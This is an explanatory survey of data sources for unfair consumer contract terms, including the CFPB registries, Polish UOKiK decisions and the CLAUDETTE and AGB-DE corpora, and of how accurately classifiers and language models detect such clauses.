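One trade association used CFPB data to test whether companies with arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, are the subject of more complaints to the CFPB or more enforcement actions by it. It found no statistically significant relationship with either. The association was opposing regulation at the time, which is a reason for care. The result is also weaker than it looks, because customers encounter an arbitration clause only when they already have a dispute, and they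 will probably complain about the dispute rather than the clause.

The European Commission sometimes coordinates joint action by European authorities against a trader that operates in several countries. The trader usually promises to change its terms or practices, and the Commission describes these promises in press releases. A researcher would have to compare the old and new terms to find out which clauses had changed, and the promise would still not be a ruling on the old ones.

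### The American registry of form contracts

The CFPB's proposed rule *Registry of Supervised Nonbanks That Use Form Contracts* (2023) would have required lenders, debt collectors and other nonbank financial companies to report every year on contract terms that limited consumers' legal protections. It covered waivers of legal claims, caps on liability, restrictions on where and when a consumer could sue, bans on class actions, limits on complaints and reviews, and arbitration agreements. Companies would also have reported any court or arbitration decision on whether such a term was enforceable, and the bureau intended to publish the results.

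When the CFPB announced the plan, it argued that some of these terms mislead consumers into believing that they are enforceable. Even a consumer who reads the contract carefully may give up a claim she could have won, because she believes what it says.

The Polish register listed clauses that had lost in court but did not record how many companies used similar ones. The American registry would have covered an estimated 7,300 companies, whether or not their terms were lawful, and the reported court decisions would have supplied verdicts for some of them. It would have shown how common a type of clause was, including among companies that no authority had ever pursued.

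The bureau, under new leadership, withdrew the proposal on 29 October 2025. The CFPB's withdrawal notice, *Registry of Supervised Nonbanks That Use Form Contracts* (2025), gives the bureau's reasons. The original estimate was that companies would spend 202,875 hours on registration, an average of about 28 hours each, with half of that time spent searching their own contracts for terms on the list. The bureau now considered this too much for benefits it called speculative. It argued that most of the registered terms would have been lawful and that a public list would have stigmatised the companies that used them. Some consumer groups had said they would use the registry to embarrass companies.

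Supporters of the proposal expected other regulators, consumer organisations and a few vocal consumers to use it, but did not claim that many consumers would. One supporter suggested that companies could submit the whole contract, which would be less work than filling in structured fields. Complete contracts might also have been better for research, since they would include ordinary clauses and the surrounding text, though somebody else would have had to find the relevant terms.

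The bureau also complained that neither it nor the commenters had data on how common unlawful terms were. This is a slightly odd reason not to collect contract terms, although the registry alone would have counted restrictive terms without showing which were unlawful. The bureau also considered and rejected a registry of only prohibited terms, partly because companies would have to spend significant resources working out which of their terms the law prohibited. If a lender's own lawyers find that hard, research assistants probably would too.

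On the same day the bureau abolished a second registry, which already existed. It required certain financial companies other than banks to report final public orders that government agencies had obtained or issued against them, as the CFPB explains in *Registry of Nonbank Covered Persons Subject to Certain Agency and Court Orders* (2025). According to the law firm Orrick's note *CFPB rescinds its nonbank registry rule in full* (2025), the rule took effect on 16 September 2024, so it lasted a little over thirteen months. The orders remain public, but a researcher has to collect them from the agencies that issued them.

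### Filling the columns by machine

It is uncertain whether software could extract the harder fields reliably. Some evidence comes from online content moderation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report their decisions to remove or restrict content to a public database and to choose one of seventeen categories for each decision. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) tested how well these categories fit the platforms' own rules. They had the language model GPT-4.1 classify passages from 447 policy documents of 31 services, after giving it descriptions of the categories and twenty worked examples.

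One of the researchers then labelled 75 passages by hand without seeing the model's answers. For the fourteen categories that name a specific kind of harm, the model found 17 of the 40 labels the researcher had assigned and added 40 that the researcher had not. Its precision was therefore 0.298 and its recall 0.425, for an F1 of 0.351. Accuracy was 94%, but a program that assigned no labels would have scored 96%, because most categories do not apply to any given passage.

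Some of the model's apparent errors may be the annotator's. The single annotator had no formal legal training, and Ranucci and colleagues could not tell the two kinds of error apart. They put more weight on a flaw in the categories. One of the seventeen covers other violations of a platform's terms, and almost any forbidden post fits both that category and a more specific one. A dataset of consumer-law decisions could have the same problem. If the possible types of harm were "misleading information", "unfair clause" and "other breach of consumer law", a concealed termination fee would fit all three. A separate yes-or-no column for each type would avoid forcing a choice between them.

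The task in the test was also harder than copying a fine or a section number from a Polish decision. It is more relevant to a column such as "evidence that customers misunderstood the term", which software could fill in only by weighing several pages of reasons.

### Settlements without findings

Many enforcement cases end in a settlement, and American companies commonly settle consumer cases without admitting or denying the allegations. The resulting order may ban a practice and require large refunds, but the claim that the practice was unlawful remains the agency's allegation. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because refunds cost less than litigation.

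Poland's UOKiK can issue a commitment decision, which accepts a company's offer to change its conduct, instead of declaring a clause unfair. One of its three clause decisions in 2025 was of this type. In a related kind of case, over changes to its customer agreement, PayPal committed to stop the practice, refund the associated fees and pay compensation. UOKiK's public summary called the clause behind the changes "unfair". A researcher who took labels from press releases would therefore record a finding of unfairness, even though the type of decision was a commitment.

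The difference has legal consequences. UOKiK (2025) explained in its notice for another decision, RŁO 5/2025, that once such a decision is final, its finding that a company engaged in a practice binds the civil courts, so a customer who sues does not have to prove this again.

Energia dla pokoleń had also asked for a commitment decision, and argued that UOKiK should drop the case because the company no longer used the disputed provisions. UOKiK refused. If it had agreed, the same twelve provisions would have entered a dataset with a weaker label. A dataset therefore needs one column for how each case ended and another for whether the decision is final, since a court may still overturn it.

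### Which cases authorities bring

In 2025 UOKiK received 38,742 reports about consumer matters. It opened 134 preliminary investigations into consumer cases and 16 new proceedings on unfair clauses. The three clause decisions it issued that year mostly came from earlier work, because these cases are slow. The heat pump case took 27 months from the first investigation to the decision. UOKiK also sent 232 "soft calls", letters asking a company to explain or change its practices. A clause that a company removes after such a letter may have been as unfair as a banned one, but UOKiK never publicly rules on it.

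With so few decisions, the absence of one is very weak evidence that a clause is fair. Suppose a lawyer thinks a clause is 50% likely to be unfair, that authorities challenge 2% of unfair clauses, and that they never challenge fair ones. Learning that no authority has challenged the clause should lower her estimate only to about 49.5%. A dataset that recorded such clauses as "fair" would be wrong about almost half of them.

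The few cases that authorities bring are also unusual. Complaints prompted UOKiK's decisions against two renewable energy companies, Polska Energia and Am Eco Energy, according to the agency's February press release (UOKiK, 2025). Following complaints is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but people complain about problems they have noticed. A buyer can see on her bill that her solar panels produce too little electricity, but she won't notice that she has given up a legal right she never needed. Decisions that start from complaints will therefore tend to miss the mistakes that consumers never discover, and a program that learns from consumers' choices is likely to misclassify those mistakes as preferences.

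## Terms of service labelled by lawyers

Lawyers who read a whole contract can mark unfair clauses before anyone complains about them, and can also supply the examples of fair clauses that the Polish register lacked. Lippi and colleagues built their CLAUDETTE corpus this way from the terms of service of 50 online platforms, including Airbnb, Netflix and Tinder. They picked large, established services and used the latest version of their terms for European customers. Of the 12,011 sentences, 1,032 (8.6%) contain a clause that the lawyers considered potentially or clearly unfair. The share ranges from 3.3% in Microsoft's terms to 16.2% in those of TrueCaller, a caller identification app.

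The researchers wanted to help consumer organisations bring abstract control cases. Before going to court, an organisation's lawyers have to choose contracts, search them for suspect clauses, assess what they find and draft the case. CLAUDETTE was meant to do the searching, so that a senior lawyer could concentrate on the assessment. Labelling a suspect clause is useful even if she later decides that it is fair.

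### Eight kinds of clause, three grades

The lawyers looked for eight kinds of clause. Five came from earlier research on online contracts, and the team added arbitration, the removal of users' content, and "contract by using", which binds people to the terms just because they use the service.

| Kind of clause | Unfair examples | Clearly fair (1) | Potentially unfair (2) | Clearly unfair (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
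| Jurisdiction | 68 | Consumer can sue where she lives | – | Courts in another city or country |
| Choice of law | 70 | Law of the consumer's country | Any other law | – |
| Limits on liability | 296 | Provider accepts the liability it cannot exclude | Broad types of loss, or blanket phrases such as "to the fullest extent permissible by law" | Physical injury, intentional harm, gross negligence |
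| Changes to terms or service | 188 | – | Always | – |
| Termination by the provider | 236 | – | For stated reasons | At any time for any reason, or without notice |
| Contract by using | 117 | – | Always | – |
| Content removal | 118 | – | Under stated conditions | At the provider's full discretion, or with neither notice nor a way to retrieve the content |
| Arbitration | 44 | Fully optional (no example found) | All other cases | Abroad, or not based on law |

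The examples add up to 1,137, more than the number of unfair sentences, because some sentences contain several kinds of clause.

Two termination clauses show the difference between grades 2 and 3. Dropbox could close an account, with notice, if the user broke the terms, put others at risk, or had no paid account and had not used the service for twelve consecutive months. The lawyers gave this clause a 2. Academia.edu, a website for sharing research papers, could end the service and the contract at its sole discretion, at any time and without notice. The lawyers gave that clause a 3. Many users would probably find Dropbox's reasons acceptable, but the scheme has no rule for a clearly fair termination clause, so 2 was the best grade the clause could get.

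The lawyers graded passages separately, even when one cancelled out another. Dropbox's terms sent disputes to courts in San Francisco County, and the lawyers graded that sentence 3. They gave a 1 to the next sentence, which exempted people, such as EU residents, whose national law lets them sue at home. A Spanish customer could therefore still sue in Spain, and a program that counted the first sentence against her would be wrong.

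One sentence can also get two grades. A sentence in Rovio's licence let the company choose whether to settle a dispute in the customer's local courts or by arbitration in Helsinki, in English. The lawyers graded that sentence 1 for jurisdiction and 3 for arbitration.

### What "potentially unfair" means

Grade 2 often reflects the lack of a court ruling rather than how objectionable the lawyers found a clause. Lippi and colleagues thought there was a good argument that contract-by-using clauses were unfair, but they graded all of them 2 because the Court of Justice had never assessed one. They treated unilateral change clauses the same way.

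Some of these clauses could stay at grade 2 indefinitely. A national court may strike one down even if the Court of Justice has never assessed a similar clause, so anyone who updates the labels would also have to follow national case law.

In other cases the lawyers lacked facts rather than a ruling. Facebook's terms specified Californian law, and whether that is unfair depends partly on how well Californian law protects the consumer. A court's decision on one contract might not settle the matter for every contract that specifies a foreign law.

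### More contracts and more languages

In *Memory networks for consumer protection*, Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues (2020) doubled the corpus to 100 contracts and 21,063 sentences, 2,346 of which contain a potentially or clearly unfair clause. Four legal experts collected and analysed the contracts over eighteen months, using the original guidelines. The contracts date from different years. For example, the team retrieved one version of the terms for Endomondo, a fitness app, in January 2016 and Airbnb's terms in November 2019.

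The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect on 25 May 2018. In the weeks around that date, providers began adding clauses that made their privacy policies part of the contract, so that a user who accepted the terms also accepted the policy. The project added a ninth category for these clauses and always grades them 2 (Lagioia, Jabłonowska and colleagues, 2022, *AI in Search of Unfairness in Consumer Contracts*).

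The 100 contracts cover a narrower range of businesses than the Polish register. Lagioia and colleagues count 20 from gaming and entertainment, 17 from social networks and dating, and 14 from travel and similar intermediaries. The rest come from other online services and shops, and there is no category for banks, insurers or energy suppliers. The harms can still overlap. Endomondo's terms excluded liability for injuries from physical activity, even if negligence by its owner, Under Armour, had contributed to them. The lawyers graded this clause clearly unfair, and it resembles the gym's clause in the Polish register.

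The English collection later grew to 142 contracts. For *Unfair clause detection in terms of service across multiple languages* (2024), Galassi, Lagioia and colleagues searched for the same contracts in other languages and found 88 in German, 79 in Italian and 55 in Polish. They selected 50 available in all four languages, doubling an earlier corpus of 25. They preferred contracts whose language versions matched closely, so the corpus probably understates how much such versions usually differ.

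Even so, some differences between the language versions remained. Spotify's English terms made the privacy policy part of the agreement, which the lawyers marked as potentially unfair, but the corresponding German sentence left the policy out. Two people who accept Spotify's terms may therefore have agreed to different things, depending on which language version each accepted.

Galassi and colleagues inferred that at least 68 of the 150 non-English documents were translations from English. The German versions differed most from the English ones, and the researchers suspect that people who knew German law drafted them more carefully. If so, a German clause may lack an unfairness label because the company's lawyers removed the unfair wording before publishing it.

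### Reuse in benchmarks

Developers of language models often use the CLAUDETTE corpora through benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. *LexGLUE* (2021), a benchmark of English legal texts, uses the original 50 contracts. The model must label each sentence with the kinds of unfair term it contains, if any, without rating how unfair they are. The training contracts date from 2006 to 2016 and the test contracts from 2017, so the benchmark tests whether a model can classify newer wording.

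*LegalBench* (2023), a benchmark for legal reasoning, includes a task in which a model identifies which of the eight categories, if any, a clause belongs to. One example is an Airbnb clause under which users accept new terms by continuing to use the platform. A model can identify the topic of this clause without assessing whether it is fair.

*Computational Law* (2025) describes LEXTREME as a collection of 11 legal datasets in 24 languages. It includes the earlier parallel corpus, with two tasks that *MultiLegalPile* (2023) describes as classifying a sentence's level of unfairness and identifying its topic. LEXTREME therefore keeps the unfairness grades that *LexGLUE* and *LegalBench* drop. *MultiLegalPile* counts 100 contracts in the corpus, but these are 25 contracts, each in four languages, and are easy to confuse with the 100 different English contracts that Ruggeri and colleagues used.

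Other researchers reduce the three grades to two. In *When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021), a model only has to separate potentially unfair clauses from the rest. *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* (2021) includes an instruction to mark a sentence as potentially unfair even if it seems clearly unfair. *Text to Trust* (2025) uses the 9,414 sentences left after Lippi and colleagues discarded very short fragments, and calls the same 1,032 positive examples "unfair". One of its examples lets a company change the price of phone calls at any time by posting the new rates on its website. Under the original rules, the lawyers could not grade a unilateral change as worse than potentially unfair.

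This merging hides how few clauses the lawyers labelled clearly unfair. Clauses on changes, choice of law and contract by using make up 375 of the 1,137 unfair examples in the first corpus, and the rules don't allow any of them to be labelled clearly unfair. The imbalance is greater among the 629 liability clauses in the larger corpus. Lagioia and colleagues found that these clauses contain 1,595 references to particular practices, such as excluding liability for viruses or lost profits. Only about 20 of those references concern gross negligence, intentional harm or injury, the exclusions that the rules treat as clearly unfair. If the lawyers followed the rules, at least 600 of the 629 clauses are only potentially unfair.

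Merging the grades matters little to a lawyer who uses the software to search contracts, because she would check both kinds of clause anyway. It matters more for preference inference, because it is much easier to believe that a consumer made a mistake by giving up compensation for an injury than by letting Dropbox close an account she had not used for a year.

The "fair" class also mixes clauses that the lawyers examined and graded 1 with thousands of sentences that fit none of the eight categories. One example in *When Does Pretraining Help?* is only a notice that a section contains additional terms for particular services. The scheme also has no category for the automatic renewals listed in the Directive's Annex, so a sentence containing only such a clause would count as fair.

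### German consumer contracts

*AGB-DE* (Braun and Matthes, 2024) covers everyday German consumer contracts, including those of online shops, gyms and telecoms providers, whereas CLAUDETTE covers online platforms ("AGB" is the German abbreviation for standard terms). Five fully qualified lawyers from two consumer organisations chose 93 contracts according to their professional interests and assessed 3,764 clauses between 2021 and 2023. They marked 179, or 4.8%, as potentially void.

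That share cannot be compared directly with CLAUDETTE's 8.6%, because a clause in *AGB-DE* is a whole section of a contract and contains three sentences on average. The lawyers also used a different criterion, marking a clause if they thought a consumer living in Germany could successfully challenge it in court. A clause is void if it contradicts the law, so the label can cover breaches of rules other than the unfairness test.

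Lippi and colleagues had the middle grade for unsettled questions, but *AGB-DE* has only two labels. Its lawyers adopted the interpretation more favourable to consumers when courts disagreed about a rule, so a disputed clause could get the same label as one that the German Civil Code plainly bans.

Collecting and labelling the contracts cost about 110,000 euros, or roughly 29 euros per clause and 615 euros per potentially void clause. To save money, the team had only one lawyer assess each clause after an initial trial.

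The lawyers could write a comment explaining each verdict, but they did not want the comments published. Braun and Matthes do report that warranty clauses were often void because they gave customers too little time to report defects, and payment clauses because they imposed excessive charges for late payment. For many other clauses, readers have to guess the reason. One potentially void clause replaces any invalid provision with the rule closest to its economic purpose. The lawyers probably objected because this could preserve part of the advantage that the trader had tried to gain unlawfully, an effect few customers would understand from reading the clause.

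The topics cover more of ordinary shopping than CLAUDETTE's eight categories do. The corpus has 642 clauses about payment, 506 about withdrawing from a purchase and 475 about delivery. The lawyers considered only two of the 147 clauses about prices potentially void, which may partly reflect the exemption for core terms.

Braun and Matthes removed the companies' names, partly because a wrong label could harm a business. They kept a number for each contract, so researchers can keep its clauses together when they split the data. The two consumer organisations took legal action over the worst clauses they found. The outcomes of those cases would be a good check on the labels, but an outsider would find it hard to match a case to its clause without the companies' names.

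Braun and Matthes knew of no legally annotated corpus of comparable size in a language other than English. The Polish *PAC* dataset contains more texts, but it is unclear whether lawyers labelled them.

### Labels from volunteers and shoppers

*Harmful Terms and Where to Find Them* (2025) covers unfavourable financial terms on shopping websites. It includes a category for unfavourable legal terms but leaves dividing them further to later work. Because "unfavourable" is not a legal verdict, the label could include charges that the Directive exempts as part of the price. The labels may therefore help find bad bargains, but they carry less legal authority than a lawyer's finding of unfairness.

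Volunteers on the website Terms of Service; Didn't Read (ToS;DR) have produced a large set of lay labels by annotating terms and privacy policies. A volunteer matches a passage to a prepared statement, called a case, such as "This service tracks you on other websites", and a moderator accepts or rejects the match. Cases are rated good, neutral, bad or blocker, and a document with enough approved matches gets a letter grade, according to *Automated Detection and Analysis of Data Practices Using A Real-World Corpus* (2024).

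Three of the cases concern whether users can delete their own content. One applies if they can, another if they cannot, and the third if they cannot but "it makes sense for this service". The third lets volunteers consider the nature of the service, as the Directive requires courts to do, although the volunteers are not applying the legal test.

*PolicyLR* (2024) uses the data to test software that reads privacy policies, and counts 246 cases and 1,074 annotated policies. All the examples are positive, so if nobody has marked a policy as allowing tracking, the service might not track people, or volunteers might not have reached that paragraph. The Polish register had a similar gap.

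Rejected matches could fill part of the gap. *Demystifying Legalese* (2024) collected records that include the passage, the case, comments and a status of pending, accepted, declined or changes requested. In a declined match, one volunteer thought the passage fit the case, but a moderator was not convinced. The moderator may have objected only that the passage doesn't support the statement, so a rejection is not evidence that the practice is harmless.

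ToS;DR's ratings may reflect what some users want better than a lawyer's verdict does. But people who volunteer to read terms of service are unusual and may care more about tracking than most users do. The work is also slow. *Identifying Terms and Conditions Important to Consumers using Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out that a volunteer must read the whole document, highlight the important sentences and explain the choice. It explores a faster method, paying online workers to identify the terms that matter to consumers. Their answers would be more direct evidence of preferences than a finding of unfairness, though still only about terms the workers had been asked to consider.

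None of these collections shows how often a company uses a clause. The EU's public database of content moderation decisions can help with clauses on content removal. Eßer and Spanakis, whose work Ranucci and colleagues summarise, annotated 100 of TikTok's explanations for its decisions and linked them to the most relevant clauses. Both the explanations and the clauses were often so broad that they could cover almost anything. A researcher could therefore know that TikTok had removed a post without knowing exactly which contractual power it had relied on.

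### The lawyers' reasons

For five of the categories, Ruggeri and colleagues also published rationales, which are short sentences explaining why a clause may be unfair. They left out the other three original categories because nearly all the clauses in each had the same rationale. They published 19 rationales for liability, 17 for content removal, 28 for termination, 7 for changes and 8 for arbitration. Two of the liability rationales share the identifier "dataloss", and one covers only part of what the other does, which probably explains why Lagioia and colleagues and *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) count 18 for liability.

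A clause can have several rationales. One sentence in the terms of Box, a file storage service, has seven, including that the company excludes liability for lost data and for lost profits. A learning algorithm that treated each rationale as a separate harm would count this sentence seven times.

The rationales could help separate exploited errors from other unfair clauses if they described what consumers had misunderstood. Sorting all 79 entries by what they mention gives the following result:

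| Category | Entries | Trader's powers or exclusions only | Notice or consent | Consumer's misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on liability | 19 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Content removal | 17 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Termination | 28 | 26 | 2 | 0 |
| Changes | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Arbitration | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 79 | 70 | 9 | 0 |

Two termination entries are hard to place. They cover clauses that give no grounds or refer to grounds stated elsewhere, so they arguably also concern what the consumer knows. Moving them would raise the count from nine to eleven, but the last column would still contain only zeros.

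Six of the nine entries concern a lack of notice when the provider later changes the terms, interrupts the service, deletes content or closes an account. They include clauses that make consumers check the website for new terms. A consumer may well be unaware of such a change without having misunderstood the contract when she accepted it. Another entry concerns clauses that let the provider end the contract if the consumer objects to the terms, which she can do only if she knows something about them.

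Only the two arbitration entries concern how consumers accept terms. One covers clauses that treat accepting the terms of service as agreeing to arbitration, and the other covers clauses that apply arbitration unless the consumer opts out. Both kinds of clause make it easy to agree to arbitration by accident, so these entries would be a sensible place to start looking for exploited errors, though they don't record whether a particular consumer had noticed the clause.

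The catalogue includes an entry for clauses that exclude the trader's liability even if the trader knew, or should have known, that damage was possible.

Many of the rationales describe what a clause allows without explaining what is wrong with it. The content removal list includes removing material to comply with a court order or protect someone's safety. One termination entry covers closing a registered sex offender's account. A program that treated every rationale as something users would refuse if they understood it would wrongly infer that people on a dating app object to closing such accounts.

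## How software detects unfair clauses, and how accurately

Most programs that researchers have trained on these corpora classify one sentence at a time, as "positive" if it probably contains a potentially or clearly unfair clause and "negative" otherwise. They learn the difference from sentences that lawyers have labelled.

This simplifies the lawyers' work by merging grades 2 and 3 into one positive class and usually ignoring the neighbouring sentences. Dropbox's sentence about San Francisco courts is therefore a positive example, despite the exception for EU residents. Lippi and colleagues recognised that such an exception could make a jurisdiction clause fair, but left using context to later work.

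### One clause through the CLAUDETTE detector

For example, the lawyers graded Academia.edu's clause on ending the service "at its sole discretion" as clearly unfair. The detector first splits each contract into sentences and drops fragments of fewer than five words. Across the 50 contracts, 11% of the remaining sentences are positive.

Next, the software converts the sentence into a list of numbers, one for each word and each pair of neighbouring words in its vocabulary. The number is zero if the sentence lacks that word or pair. Otherwise it is typically the number of occurrences multiplied by a factor that is larger for rarer terms, so "sole discretion" gets more weight than "of the". The detector adds similar counts for parts of speech. This representation, called a bag of words, loses nearly all information about word order.

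A support vector machine (SVM) then scores the list. During training it finds a weight w for each place, and a constant b, that separate the positive examples from the negative ones by as wide a margin as possible while tolerating some errors. For a new sentence x it calculates

score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b,

and a score above zero counts as positive.

The combined version of the detector has eight of these classifiers, one for each kind of clause, and flags a sentence if any of them returns a positive score. The termination classifier should be the one that flags the Academia.edu clause. The same contract contains a nearly identical sentence about changes, with "modify" in place of "discontinue or terminate". Even if the classifiers confused the two sentences, the detector would still flag both.

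To see which phrases mattered, Lippi and colleagues looked for word pairs much more common in positive examples than in negative ones. They list twelve, including "sole discretion", "any time", "reserves the", "we may" and "liable for". The Academia.edu clause contains six of the twelve.

Relying on such phrases also causes errors. Galassi and colleagues built a similar detector for other languages and found that it sometimes flagged clauses that let users delete their own content at any time. These clauses favour the consumer, so they cannot be unfair under the Directive, but a bag of words contains little information about who may do what to whom.

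Lippi and colleagues tested each method 50 times, each time holding back one contract and training on the others. This kept a company's repeated phrases from appearing in both the training and the test data.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every sentence | 0.123 | 1.000 | 0.217 |
| Neural network (LSTM) | 0.696 | 0.723 | 0.698 |
| Neural network (CNN) | 0.729 | 0.739 | 0.722 |
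| SVM comparing grammatical structure | 0.777 | 0.718 | 0.739 |
| One SVM on word counts | 0.729 | 0.830 | 0.769 |
| Eight SVMs that label sentences in sequence | 0.848 | 0.720 | 0.772 |
| Eight SVMs on word counts | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.784 |
| Vote among five SVM methods | 0.828 | 0.798 | 0.806 |

A majority vote among the five methods had the best F1 score. The public website used the eight SVMs because they needed much less computing and were nearly as good. The neural networks of the time did worse than simple word counts, perhaps because 50 contracts were too few to train them.

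The vote detected from 76.6% of unfair clauses on unilateral changes to 89.7% of those on jurisdiction. Sorting clauses already known to be unfair by kind was easier, with F1 scores from 0.745 for content removal to 0.970 for jurisdiction.

### When unfair clauses are rarer

CLAUDETTE's flags are less reliable when unfair clauses are rarer, as are those of a classifier for Polish clauses. CLAUDETTE's eight SVMs have a recall of about 0.78 and a precision of about 0.81. If 110 of 1,000 sentences (11%) were unfair, the SVMs would find about 86 of them and wrongly flag about 21 of the other 890, a false alarm rate of 2.3%.

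At 4.8% positive, the share in the German *AGB-DE* corpus, the same error rates give about 37 hits and 22 false alarms, and precision falls to about 0.63. At 1%, there would be 8 hits and 23 false alarms, so three out of four flags would be wrong. In general, with recall r, false alarm rate f and a share π of positive sentences,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

F1 depends on precision, so it also falls as unfair clauses become rarer. Two F1 scores are therefore hard to compare unless the test sets contain similar shares of unfair clauses.

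### Comparing a clause with the lawyers' reasons

When an SVM flags a clause, its output doesn't include a legal reason. Ruggeri and colleagues tried to provide one with a memory network, a neural network that can retrieve information from a stored set of texts. The network compares each clause with the lawyers' rationales for five kinds of clause. The lawyers linked Academia.edu's termination clause to two rationales, missing grounds for termination and missing notice.

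The network turns the clause into a list of numbers q and each rationale into a list mᵢ. It calculates how well each rationale matches the clause and converts the result into a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. It then combines the rationales in proportion to their weights,

c = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …,

attaches c to q, and classifies the result as unfair or not. The weights need not add up to 1, so the network can select several rationales or none. The selected rationales serve as the explanation.

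Ruggeri and colleagues trained the network in two ways. Under weak supervision, it received the list of rationales but had to work out for itself which ones applied to a clause. Under strong supervision, it also received the lawyers' links between clauses and rationales, with a penalty for preferring the wrong ones. For each pair of a correct and an incorrect rationale, the penalty was

max(0, 0.5 − w₊ + w₋),

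where w₊ is the weight of the correct rationale and w₋ that of the incorrect one. If the weights were 0.6 and 0.3, the penalty would be 0.2. It disappears once the gap reaches 0.5.

The table gives F1 scores for the SVM and the two versions of the network. The last two columns show how often the strongly supervised network's first choice of rationale was correct, and how often always choosing the most common rationale would have been correct.

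| Kind of clause | SVM | Weak supervision | Strong supervision | First choice correct | Most common rationale correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | 0.350 | 0.503 | 0.526 | 74% | 70% |
| Content removal | 0.538 | 0.596 | 0.606 | 38% | 55% |
| Limits on liability | 0.636 | 0.649 | 0.659 | 32% | 68% |
| Termination | 0.636 | 0.664 | 0.666 | 39% | 39% |
| Changes | 0.673 | 0.670 | 0.665 | 85% | 84% |

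The network helped most with arbitration clauses, the rarest kind, which appear in about one sentence in 200, and did not help with change clauses. All the scores are lower than the original detector's, partly because the network had to find each kind of clause separately, and each kind is much rarer than unfair clauses as a whole.

The rationales probably do not account for all of the gains. Under weak supervision, the network selected no rationale for any termination clause, yet it scored 0.664 to the SVM's 0.636. Rationales with low weights may have had some influence, but much of this gain probably came from other features of the network.

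The explanations are even weaker. Even under strong supervision, the network selected a rationale for only 17% of unfair liability clauses and 15% of unfair content removal clauses. The "first choice" figures cover only these clauses. For liability, its first choice was right about a third of the time, whereas always giving the most common reason would have been right for two thirds of all unfair liability clauses.

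Strong supervision made the network more selective. For one clause about removing features from a service, the strongly supervised network selected only the correct rationale, while the weakly supervised one selected nearly every rationale on the list. Ruggeri and colleagues also mention an initial evaluation of the explanations with legal experts but do not report its results.

### Contracts in other languages

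A detector that learned from English contracts cannot read a Polish one, and hiring lawyers to label a new corpus is expensive. Galassi and colleagues compared four ways to extend a detector to German, Italian and Polish:

1. Lawyers label contracts in the new language, and a new detector learns from them.
2. Software matches the sentences of an English contract with those of its German version, for example, and copies the labels across.
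3. Software translates the labelled English sentences, and a new detector learns from the translations.
4. Software translates each new contract into English, and the English detector classifies it.

The researchers used a single SVM with plain word counts throughout. In preliminary tests on German contracts, it reached an F1 of 0.638, against 0.478 for an SVM using sentence representations from BERT, an early and fairly small language model. They had not trained BERT further on the contracts, which might have improved the second score.

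| Strategy | German | Italian | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels by lawyers | 0.638 | 0.621 | 0.630 |
| Labels copied from English versions | 0.620 | 0.604 | 0.619 |
| Training sentences translated from English | 0.620 | 0.612 | 0.608 |
| New contract translated by Google Translate | 0.677 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| New contract translated by Opus-MT | 0.676 | 0.662 | 0.575 |
| New contract translated by Apache Joshua | 0.538 | 0.535 | 0.509 |

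With Google Translate, translating the new contract into English worked at least as well as making new labels in German, Italian and Polish, although the improvement was statistically significant only for German. Opus-MT, an open-source system, did well on German and Italian but not on Polish. Joshua, an older system, did badly on all three. The method therefore needs good machine translation, which has become easier to get.

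Many of the contracts had been translated from English, which may have made them easier to translate back. This is probably not the whole explanation, because German gained the most from the strategy even though the German versions differed most from the English ones.

Copying labels between language versions of a contract was only slightly worse than creating new ones. It failed mainly where the versions did not match, for example because a German contract had an extra clause on liability or one long English sentence had become two. Even good translation cannot help the English detector recognize a kind of clause that its training labels leave out.

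### Ordinary German contracts

Unfair clauses were much harder to detect in the German corpus *AGB-DE*. Braun and Matthes tested an SVM, three language models further trained on the corpus, and GPT-3.5, which received only instructions. None reached an F1 above 0.54.

The shortage of void clauses was a problem, since the training set contained fewer than 140. Braun and Matthes therefore made a smaller version of the corpus, with at most 100 clauses for each combination of topic and verdict. This removed many valid clauses and raised the share of void ones in the test set to 11% (37 of 345).

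On the reduced set, a German version of BERT did best, with an F1 of 0.54. It found 21 of the 37 void clauses and wrongly flagged 20 valid ones. GPT-3.5 found 34 of the void clauses, a recall of 0.92, but also flagged 237 of the 308 valid ones, which gave it a precision of 0.13 and an F1 of 0.22. A lawyer using GPT-3.5 would still have to check the clauses it flagged, which were nearly four fifths of the total.

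GPT-3.5 had the same recall on the full test set as on the reduced one, but its precision on the full set was 0.06 and its F1 only 0.11. It wrongly flagged roughly three quarters of the valid clauses in both tests. Its score was twice as high on the reduced set mainly because that set had fewer valid clauses. Training BERT on the reduced set improved its results on the full set, but its best F1 there was 0.35.

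The lawyers found clauses limiting liability relatively simple to assess because the German Civil Code is explicit about such limits, but no model detected more than a quarter of the void ones. Braun and Matthes suggest the wording is the problem, because a single sentence often contains several exclusions and exceptions.

GPT-3.5 also had to explain its answers, and its explanations were often right about the law but wrong about the clause. One clause sent disputes to the seller's local court if the customer was a merchant. GPT-3.5 wrote that this would disadvantage consumers, although the clause did not apply to them. Another clause let customers withdraw from a purchase through their online account. GPT-3.5 described this as an extra hurdle, although the clause made using the account optional. At least one other explanation relied on law that had since changed.

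### Fine-tuned and prompted language models

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on labelled examples, while prompting means giving it instructions. *Text to Trust* compared the two on the CLAUDETTE sentences, and fine-tuning appears to work much better. BERT and its smaller version, DistilBERT, had F1 scores of about 0.89 after fine-tuning. The best prompted model, OpenAI's o3-mini, had 0.58, and GPT-4o had 0.44. The prompted models all found at least 89% of the unfair sentences but also wrongly flagged many fair ones.

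However, the researchers seem to have used different test sets for the two groups of models. They fine-tuned one group on a sample with equal numbers of fair and unfair sentences, and set aside a tenth of it for testing. They say they tested the prompted models on the same tenth, but GPT-4o's precision, recall and accuracy are consistent only with a test set in which about 11% of the sentences are unfair, whereas BERT's imply that about half are.

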